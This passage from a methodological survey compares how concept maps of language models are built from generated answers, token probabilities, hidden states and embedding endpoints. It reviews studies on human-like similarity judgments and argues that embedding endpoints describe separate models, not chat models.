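The readout might explain some of GPT-3's inconsistency. If a model writes 5 for two pairs, a probability-weighted average could separate them. For example, probabilities of 0.6 on 5 and 0.4 on 6 would give the first pair an average of 5.4, while 0.9 on 5 and 0.1 on 4 would give the second 4.9. The Yes/No check has a similar weakness. GPT-3 accepted 7,845 of the 17,400 combinations, or 45 percent, and the generated answers don't show whether it was inclined to say yes. With the log-odds of Yes over No, a researcher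 could move the cutoff, as Villuri and colleagues did for a model that answered "YES" to everything. Nobody seems to have rebuilt the three maps from token probabilities.

### Larger maps from generated answers

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of colours, musical pitches and other sensations from written descriptions, such as web colour codes. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten generated ratings per pair. The best model's correlation with human judgments was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. The pitch and consonant data were new, so the models could not have memorised them. On these data, GPT-4 matched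 human judgments about as well as groups of people matched each other, which was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants.

When Marjieh and colleagues turned GPT-4's ratings into a map, the colours formed a colour wheel. For pitch, GPT-3's ratings formed a spiral that completed one turn every octave, as human judgments do. So generated text alone can recover a detailed map. Averaging ten ratings recovers some of the information that a single greedy answer loses, though some sampling noise remains.

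The largest of these studies is *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, by Du, Fu and colleagues (2024). They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices for the 1,854 THINGS objects from each of two closed models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini received pictures. They generated the replies at a temperature of 0.01 and extracted each choice from the text. They then fitted a 66-dimensional SPoSE map to each model's choices and another to 4.7 million human choices.

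| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices the map predicted correctly (guessing: 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible, given inconsistent choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The models' maps had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles, much like the human map, but lacked some of its colour dimensions, such as "red". GPT-3.5 also split food more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables, frozen treats and hot drinks.

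GPT-3.5's ceiling of 65.1 percent is low for replies generated at nearly zero temperature, possibly because many choices were close to ties. Option probabilities would have shown such ties directly. Because the model was instructed to answer before explaining, the probabilities at the answer would not have depended on an explanation.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words from people and from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The models generated their ratings as text, in four rounds. Seven of the 18 scales covered properties such as emotional arousal and concreteness, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with parts of the body. The study used a word's ratings on each of these three groups of scales as its coordinates, so every participant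 and model had three maps.

The models' maps matched those of individual people most closely on the seven general scales. For the GPT models, the average correlation was about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales and 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on scales related to vision, and suggest that training on images helped, although the two models differ in other ways.

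Their prompts listed many words at once, and the model wrote a rating beside each. The log-probabilities in such a reply would not be independent measurements, because the probability of each rating would depend on the ratings already written. A researcher who wanted to compare readouts would have to ask about one word at a time.

### Maps from text and maps from hidden states

With open models, researchers can check a map built from text against one built from the model's hidden states, as Du and colleagues did for 48 objects. The two maps correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.38 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL 7B. For both models, the map from generated choices was closer to the human map than the one from hidden states was, at 0.51 against 0.49 for Llama and 0.70 against 0.42 for Qwen2-VL. The low agreement between Qwen2-VL's two maps is not surprising, because its hidden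 states came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language part that makes the choice.

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, used 2,539 triplets of words and asked which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. They compared the majority choice of human raters with each model's written answer and with the choice implied by its hidden states. A typical person agreed with the majority 82 percent of the time. These are the results for four instruction-tuned models:

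| Model | Hidden states, best layer | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |

The small models' written answers were no better than guessing, although at most 4 percent were invalid. The hidden states had an advantage because the best layer was chosen by its agreement with people, but that advantage was hardly large enough to explain their lead of more than 30 points over the written answers. Linhardt and colleagues did not report option probabilities, which would have shown whether the small models' outputs contained the right preference but something like a bias towards the first option hid it. The gap closed in the larger models, as it did for grammar in the largest models that Song and colleagues tested.

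The most thorough comparison is *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026). It covers 5,000 common English nouns and uses more than 17.5 million replies from eight open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the *forced-choice* task, the prompt gave a noun and 16 other nouns, and the model picked the two most related to the first. In *free association*, the prompt gave one noun, and the model wrote five words associated with it. The researchers counted the written replies and used no probabilities.

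Averaged over models and layers, the forced-choice map correlated with the hidden-state map at 0.43 and the free-association map at 0.18. A map averaged from the other models' hidden states correlated at 0.74, so most of the structure is common to language models. To test whether forced choice adds anything specific to a model, Schiekiera and colleagues first predicted the similarities between new words from that shared map and two older word-vector models. Adding the forced-choice and free-association maps raised the share of variation explained from 56.9 to 58.7 percent, and nearly all of the gain came from forced choice.

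They attribute the weak result for free association to sparse data. They collected about 620 responses per noun from an open vocabulary, so two related nouns might share few of them. Log-probabilities could test this explanation. For every noun, an open model assigns a probability to every possible first association, including those it almost never writes, so researchers could compare the whole distributions for two nouns. If the map from these distributions came much closer to the hidden states, sparse sampling would explain the weak result. Otherwise, free association itself would be a poor guide to how the model arranges nouns. This test would not work on a closed model that returns only its top k log-probabilities.

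### How little compares the readouts directly

None of these studies builds one map from text and another from probabilities for the same items. The nearest is Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, who asked eight models, including GPT-4o, to rate thousands of words on 13 of the scales that Xu and colleagues used or on close relatives of them. For each word, they recorded the number the model wrote at temperature 0 and also the average of all the numbers on the scale, weighted by their probabilities:

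$$\bar{v} = \sum_{v} v \, p(v)$$

They report that the weighted average generally matched human ratings better, but give results only for that readout, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They also compared single scales and built no maps.

When Conde and colleagues rounded the human ratings and the weighted averages to whole numbers, the correlations usually changed little. This suggests that the advantage of weighted averages may be modest, and that fine gradations matter less than one might expect when a study ranks thousands of words on one scale. However, rounding an average is not the same as taking the model's most probable answer, and fine gradations may matter more for deciding which of several birds is closest to the penguin.

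Like Xu and colleagues, they found that models matched people less well on the senses than on most general scales. One study used weighted probabilities and the other used text, but they also tested different models, so the similar results are only weak evidence that the two readouts give similar large-scale structure.

At the other extreme, generated ratings may carry no information. Kauf and colleagues found that a model gave some items the same rating in every condition. Correlation requires variation, so they had to measure the model's fit to human data by distance instead. A map built from such ratings would place the items at the same point, even if the probabilities distinguished them.

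| Study | Task | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Property lists, triplets, ratings | Text |
| Marjieh and colleagues | Ratings | Text, average of ten |
| Du and colleagues | Odd one out | Text; hidden states for two open models |
| Xu and colleagues | Ratings | Text, four rounds |
| Conde and colleagues | Ratings | Text and probabilities; results for probabilities only |
| Linhardt and colleagues | Triplets | Text and hidden states |
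| Schiekiera and colleagues | Forced choice, free association | Text and hidden states |

### An experiment that would decide it

The 48 objects that Du and colleagues studied in full would be a good test set, because a human map of them already exists. For each of the 17,296 triplets, in all six orders, a researcher would record the greedy answer, 20 answers sampled at temperature 1, and the probabilities of the three options. The probabilities take 103,776 requests and the samples about 2.1 million, fewer than Du and colleagues made to each of their closed models. The models should vary in size and be open, so that the researcher can also build maps from their hidden states. The researcher should also run the rating and property-listing tasks on the same objects, with both readouts.

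Two maps can correlate poorly just because one is noisy. The researcher therefore has to split each data set in half, build a map from each half, and measure how well the halves agree. If *r_AB* is the correlation between the text map and the probability map, and *r_AA* and *r_BB* are the reliabilities of the two maps, the correlation without noise is approximately

$$r = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

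For instance, if the observed correlation is 0.80 and the two readouts have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.98. This would mean that both readouts recover almost the same map and that the probabilities are just a cheaper way to get it. A corrected correlation of 0.80 would mean that they recover different maps.

Those who favour probabilities should expect the corrected value to be well below 1, at least in small models, and the probability map to be closer to both the human and the hidden-state maps. They should also expect the three tasks to agree better when measured with probabilities, which would mean that the readout causes part of the incoherence in GPT-3.

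Those who favour generated answers should expect the text map to differ from the log-probability map mainly where the model's replies don't begin with its choice. In those cases, the text map should change less when the researcher rewords the question and better predict what the model writes in a new task, such as sorting the objects into groups.

If neither output is enough, the text and probability maps could agree almost perfectly and still differ from the hidden-state map, or two models could share an output map but have different hidden-state maps. This prediction is the hardest to test fairly, because the hidden-state map depends on the researcher's choices. In the study by Schiekiera and colleagues, the layers that best matched forced choice lay about 30 percent of the way through the network when the noun appeared in a short prompt, and about 72 percent when the noun's hidden states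 were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. Distances between hidden states can also change without affecting a model's predictions. The researcher should therefore choose the layer in advance, using a different set of words, and then test whether changing the hidden states changes the model's choices. If shifting the hidden state for "penguin" towards those for swimming animals makes the model group it with "trout" more often, the hidden-state map describes something the model uses when it chooses.

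## Why embedding endpoints do not show a chat model's concepts

An *embedding endpoint* takes a text, such as "penguin", and returns a vector, often with about a thousand entries. The vector comes from a different model than the chat model, and companies offer the service mainly for search. Researchers who cannot get a closed chat model's hidden states can study its internal representation only indirectly, through log-probabilities and generated answers. They could embed 48 nouns and have a concept map within minutes, but the map would describe the embedding model instead of the chat model.

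### How developers make an embedding model

Many recent embedding models start out as language models. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, describe the usual conversion. The developer removes the output layer, which turns hidden states into logits, and adds a *pooling* step, which combines the last-layer hidden states *h₁* to *h_L* of a text's tokens into one vector:

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_j = 1$$

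*Last-token pooling* puts all the weight on the last token, and *mean pooling* gives each of the *L* tokens in a text a weight of 1/*L*. A weighted mean gives later tokens more weight. For example, the weights for a text of three tokens are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

The pooled vectors of an unmodified language model work poorly for search, because predicting the next token doesn't require similar texts to have similar vectors. Developers therefore add *contrastive training*. They collect matched pairs, such as a question *q* and a passage *p* that answers it, together with passages *n₁* to *n_K* that do not match. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

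$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{\exp(s(q,p)/\tau)}{\exp(s(q,p)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s(q,n_k)/\tau)}$$

Here *s* is typically the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant *τ* is also called a temperature, but the developer fixes it for training, and it is unrelated to the temperature used when sampling text. The loss falls as the vectors for matched texts move closer together and the others move away.

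Suppose the question is "Which birds cannot fly?" and the matching passage is about penguins. With *τ* = 0.02, some invented similarities give these losses:

| | Penguins (match) | Robins | Trout | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 5.01 |
| After training | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

At this temperature, a gap of 0.1 in cosine corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1, so small differences in angle matter a lot. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same *τ* with about 1.6 million training examples. Each example came with three "hard negatives", which are wrong passages that resemble the right one. The passages from the other examples in its batch also served as negatives.

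In the penguin example, training moved the robin passage away from a question about birds because the question was specifically about flight. If the question had been about feathers, training would have moved the passage closer. The distances in an embedding model therefore depend on which pairs its developer chose to match.

### What separates the vector from the chat model

An embedding model has its own parameters. Even if a developer builds it from a copy of a chat model, contrastive training changes the copy, and later updates to the chat model don't affect it. A researcher who used one embedding model to study both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would get the same concept map for both, so the map could not show any difference between them.

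Embedding models are also trained for a different goal. A chat model's hidden state has to help predict what comes next, and a question and its answer usually lead to different next words. Contrastive training instead pulls the vectors of a question and its answer together. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) notes that InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, gives whole-sentence vectors a geometry that ordinary language models do not have.

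An embedding endpoint also leaves out much of the detail in a chat model's hidden states. OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers, so for a text of five tokens it computes 160 hidden states of 4,096 entries each, while an embedding endpoint might return a single vector of 1,024 entries. Many embedding models also use later tokens when computing the hidden states for each token, which a chat model cannot do. In "The penguin on the shelf is a paperback", a chat model computes its hidden states for "penguin" without using "paperback", while an embedding model that uses later tokens can represent the penguin as a book.

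Finally, the chat model does not use the embedding to write its reply. Some products use embeddings to find documents and add them to the prompt, and those documents can change the answer. But they affect the chat model only as text, as if the user had pasted them in.

### What the companies offer

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Embeddings*, the company has no embedding model of its own. The guide uses Voyage AI as its example of a provider and advises developers to compare several. A concept map built from embeddings for a study of Claude would therefore describe another company's model.

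According to the same guide, Voyage's service adds an instruction before each text it embeds for search. A query gets "Represent the query for retrieving supporting documents", and a document gets a different instruction. The word "penguin" can therefore have two vectors, with no reason to prefer one over the other as the concept of a penguin.

OpenAI offers its embedding models separately from its chat models. Neelakantan and colleagues (2022) trained such models for semantic search and classification in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*. *Safe-Embed* (2024) lists text-embedding-3-large as OpenAI's newest embedding model at the time, succeeding text-embedding-ada-002. A developer who requests a vector names an embedding model rather than a GPT model.

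*Gemini Embedding* (2025) reports that Google initialised its embedding model from Gemini. Google then trained it further, let tokens attend in both directions, averaged the token vectors, and passed the average through a linear layer that began with random values. The entries of the final vector therefore don't correspond to those of Gemini's hidden state, although information from Gemini may well survive in them.

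### The case that embeddings are close enough

That shared origin is one argument for using embeddings. Nie and colleagues took eight embedding methods, six of which involved contrastive training, and multiplied each text's embedding by the token vectors in the original language model's output layer. For "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the highest-scoring tokens included "disease", "birds" and "suscept". This suggests that converting the language model into an embedding model did not scramble its representation space.

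The conversion can also be short. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) converted language models by letting every token attend to every other, training the model to fill in masked words, and then training it with a contrastive method called SimCSE. SimCSE passes the same sentence through the model twice, with different random parts of the network switched off, and treats the two resulting vectors as a matched pair. Each of the two training steps took 1,000 updates on Wikipedia text, which the models had presumably seen before. BehnamGhader and colleagues argue that the models therefore learned almost nothing new except how to use later tokens and form a vector for a whole text. If they are right, the structure in the embeddings was already in the language model.

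Even models with no common origin may end up alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, report that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly agree about which items are close together. They propose that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their explanation, as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) sets it out, involves *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often two events occur together with how often they would by chance:

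$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \ln \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If penguins appear in 1 percent of scenes, ice in 2 percent, and both in 0.2 percent, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 10, or 2.30. In a network that has learned these regularities, the dot products between vectors would reproduce such PMI values. Since the values come from the world, any two networks that learn them well should have about the same closeness between penguins and ice.

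The most practical evidence comes from translating one model's embeddings into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that learns to do this without seeing any text embedded by both models. The table covers translation from the Granite model to two others. "Exact matches" is the share of translated vectors that were closer to the right text's vector than to any other.

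| Target model and method | Average cosine with the right vector | Exact matches | Average rank of the right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| GTR, optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| GTE, vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| GTE, optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |

Before translation with vec2vec, different models' embeddings of the same text had an average cosine similarity close to zero. Vec2vec's success in translating between them suggests that these models arrange texts in much the same way and differ mainly in their coordinates. If chat models share that arrangement, a defender of embedding endpoints could argue that an embedding is as good as a hidden state for most purposes.

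### Why a shared geometry does not settle one concept

Translation does not help with a closed chat model, because the translator needs vectors from both models. The company returns no hidden states, so nobody outside it could train the translator or check its output. The results in the table are also weaker evidence about chat models, because they come from embedding models, which were all built to give similar texts similar vectors.

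The table also shows that a high average cosine does not guarantee correct matches. With GTE as the target, optimal transport reached an average cosine of 0.85, almost as high as vec2vec's 0.87, but it found the right text in essentially none of the cases, while vec2vec succeeded.

Researchers disagree about how far large models converge. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenge the evidence on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes their result to mean that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as representations get larger. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. *The Representational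 Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that embeddings share a lot of structure but denies that they are converging on reality. It argues that the proposed endpoint is a probability distribution over events, which is not the kind of thing a representation could converge to.

Even if the hypothesis is right, two models can agree strongly overall and disagree completely about one concept, because a single concept hardly affects an overall comparison. Suppose two maps of 50 birds and 50 fish each give a pair of animals a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The maps are identical except that one puts the penguin with the birds and the other puts it with the fish. Only the 99 pairs that include the penguin differ, out of 4,950, and the correlation between the two maps is 0.96. That is far above the 0.74 that Schiekiera and colleagues found between one model's hidden-state map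 and the average of other models' maps.

The hypothesis also allows the models' representations to differ by a transformation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes it as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform". If that transformation stretches some directions more than others, the penguin's nearest neighbour may change, as it did in the earlier example of two models with identical logits.

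Agreement about distances also does not establish what a group of vectors represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* relates this to the *disjunction problem* in philosophy. If an internal state occurs for horses and also for cows seen in the dark, it could represent horses, with some mistakes, or it could represent "horse or cow in the dark". Similarity measures are not enough to determine which. Likewise, a cluster of vectors for robins, eagles and penguins might reflect the category of birds or only word associations, and the same is true of a hidden-state probe for "bird".

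### Open models before and after conversion

With open models, researchers can measure what the conversion does. BehnamGhader and colleagues compared a language model's pooled hidden states with the embeddings they made by converting the model, using ten sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A score of 100 means the model ranks the pairs exactly as people do.

| Model | Original hidden states | After conversion |
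|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | 49.2 | 71.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 63.4 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 75.9 |

The converted Mistral's embeddings match human similarity judgments much more closely than the original's pooled states do, so using them to study the original would make it look more human-like than its pooled states indicate. The original models may contain more than these pooled states show, because an average of the last layer can miss structure that is clearer in earlier layers.

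The first step alone, letting tokens attend in both directions, greatly changed the hidden states of the two older Llama models. On a Wikipedia paragraph, the cosine similarity between a token's states before and after the change was low in nearly every layer of these models, but it stayed very high in Mistral. BehnamGhader and colleagues suspect that Mistral's developers used some two-way attention in its original training. How much an embedding model differs from its source model may therefore depend on training details that outsiders don't know.

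Nie and colleagues measured how far converting a language model into an embedding model moved its pooled vectors along each of their main directions. Nearly all the movement was along the first direction. Before conversion, the tokens that best matched a text's vector were mostly words like "and" and "the". Afterwards, for a text about the release of a video game, they were words such as "game" and "November".

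That sounds like a small correction, but moving every vector by the same amount in one direction can change which items are closest. In this invented example, the conversion subtracts 4 from the first entry of every vector:

| | Penguin | Robin | Trout | Cosine, penguin and robin | Cosine, penguin and trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (7, 1) | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Embedding model | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 0.949 | 0.894 |

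The penguin is closer to the trout in the language model and to the robin in the embedding model. The second entries haven't changed.

Contrastive training can also hide differences between the models it starts from. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, made several versions of nine open base models. They gave one version more ordinary training and another a reward for predicting any synonym of the right word. As a control, they trained others with random words in place of the synonyms, as if "penguin" and "invoice" were interchangeable. They then applied the same contrastive training to every version. The results for Qwen3 1.7B, on nine similarity tests scored in the same way, were:

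| Version | Before contrastive training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.5 | 79.6 |
| More ordinary training | 44.2 | 80.1 |
| Real synonyms | 48.5 | 79.8 |
| Random words, low weight | 42.5 | 79.2 |
| Random words, full weight | 18.9 | 79.9 |

The most heavily damaged version scored slightly higher than the one trained on real synonyms. Across all nine models, the versions' scores differed by at most 0.86 points when the extra training used one collection of web text, and by at most 1.73 points when it used another. Equal scores do not prove that the maps are equal, but nobody could have told from these scores that one of the source models had learned to treat unrelated words as synonyms. This is the most direct evidence against using an embedding model to study the model behind it.

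Chan and colleagues found a similar result with reasoning models. They built embedding models from four base models and from versions of those models trained further with reinforcement learning to reason. On a large multilingual benchmark, the scores within each pair differed by less than 0.2 points. An embedding model may therefore not show that the model it was built from has been trained to reason, although Chan and colleagues think this is partly because reinforcement learning largely preserves the overall arrangement of hidden states.

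They also examined one of these pairs in more detail. Contrastive training made the overall geometry of the two models more alike, mostly within its first 200 steps, but not the local neighbourhoods. Chan and colleagues measured these by the overlap between a token's *k* nearest neighbours in each model, *N_X* and *N_Y*:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N_X \cap N_Y|}{|N_X \cup N_Y|}$$

For ten neighbours, the average overlap was 0.48 before contrastive training and 0.47 afterwards, so the models shared six or seven neighbours out of ten. These figures are for tokens in mathematical reasoning, averaged over all layers, and the overlap could differ for pooled vectors of animal names. The two embedding models had closely related sources and identical training, yet about a third of their neighbours differed. Whether the penguin's nearest neighbour is a robin or a trout depends on this kind of local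 detail.

Some differences between source models remain after contrastive training. Chan and colleagues compared embedding models made from the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 0.6B, and the one made from the post-trained version scored 12 points lower on the multilingual tests. An outsider who sees only the embeddings cannot tell which features came from the source model and which came from the contrastive training.

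A better language model does not necessarily start out with better distances between its text vectors, either. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports that the 560-million-parameter model predicted text better than the 160-million-parameter one, but its raw vectors separated matched from unmatched texts less well. Zhang and colleagues found that, before contrastive training, larger models' similarity scores tended to match human ratings slightly less well. Predicting text and arranging texts by similarity are different abilities, and an embedding endpoint measures only the second.

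### What embeddings can contribute to a concept study

Embeddings make a good baseline. If a chat model's concept map resembles the human map, the researcher should check how much of that resemblance any embedding model would produce. Let *r_MH* be the correlation between the chat model's map and the human one, and *r_ME* and *r_HE* their correlations with the embedding map. The *partial correlation* estimates what remains once the embedding map is taken into account:

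$$r_{MH \cdot E} = \frac{r_{MH} - r_{ME}\, r_{HE}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ME}^2)(1 - r_{HE}^2)}}$$

Suppose the chat model's map correlates with the human map at 0.60, and the embedding map correlates with the chat model's map at 0.70 and with the human map at 0.75. After controlling for the embedding map, the correlation between the chat model's map and the human map is only 0.16. The chat model may still organise animals as people do, but an embedding model shows most of the same agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence of anything specific to the chat model. Using embedding models from two or three companies would show whether the result depends on the choice of baseline.

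Embeddings can also help sort generated answers. If a chat model has written 2,000 descriptions of penguins, an embedding model can group "flightless" with "unable to fly" much faster than a person can. An embedding model built for search may also place "penguins can fly" close to "penguins cannot fly", since both are relevant to the same question, so the researcher should check a sample by hand. As with semantic entropy, the researcher should not use the grouping to settle the distinction under study, such as whether the chat model treats seabirds as a separate category.

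Embedding models are also a cheap source of hypotheses. If one embedding model places penguins near seals and another places them near robins, a researcher can ask the chat model which of the three animals is the odd one out. A study with a small budget could start with the triplets on which embedding models disagree, because embeddings are least able to predict the chat model's choice there.
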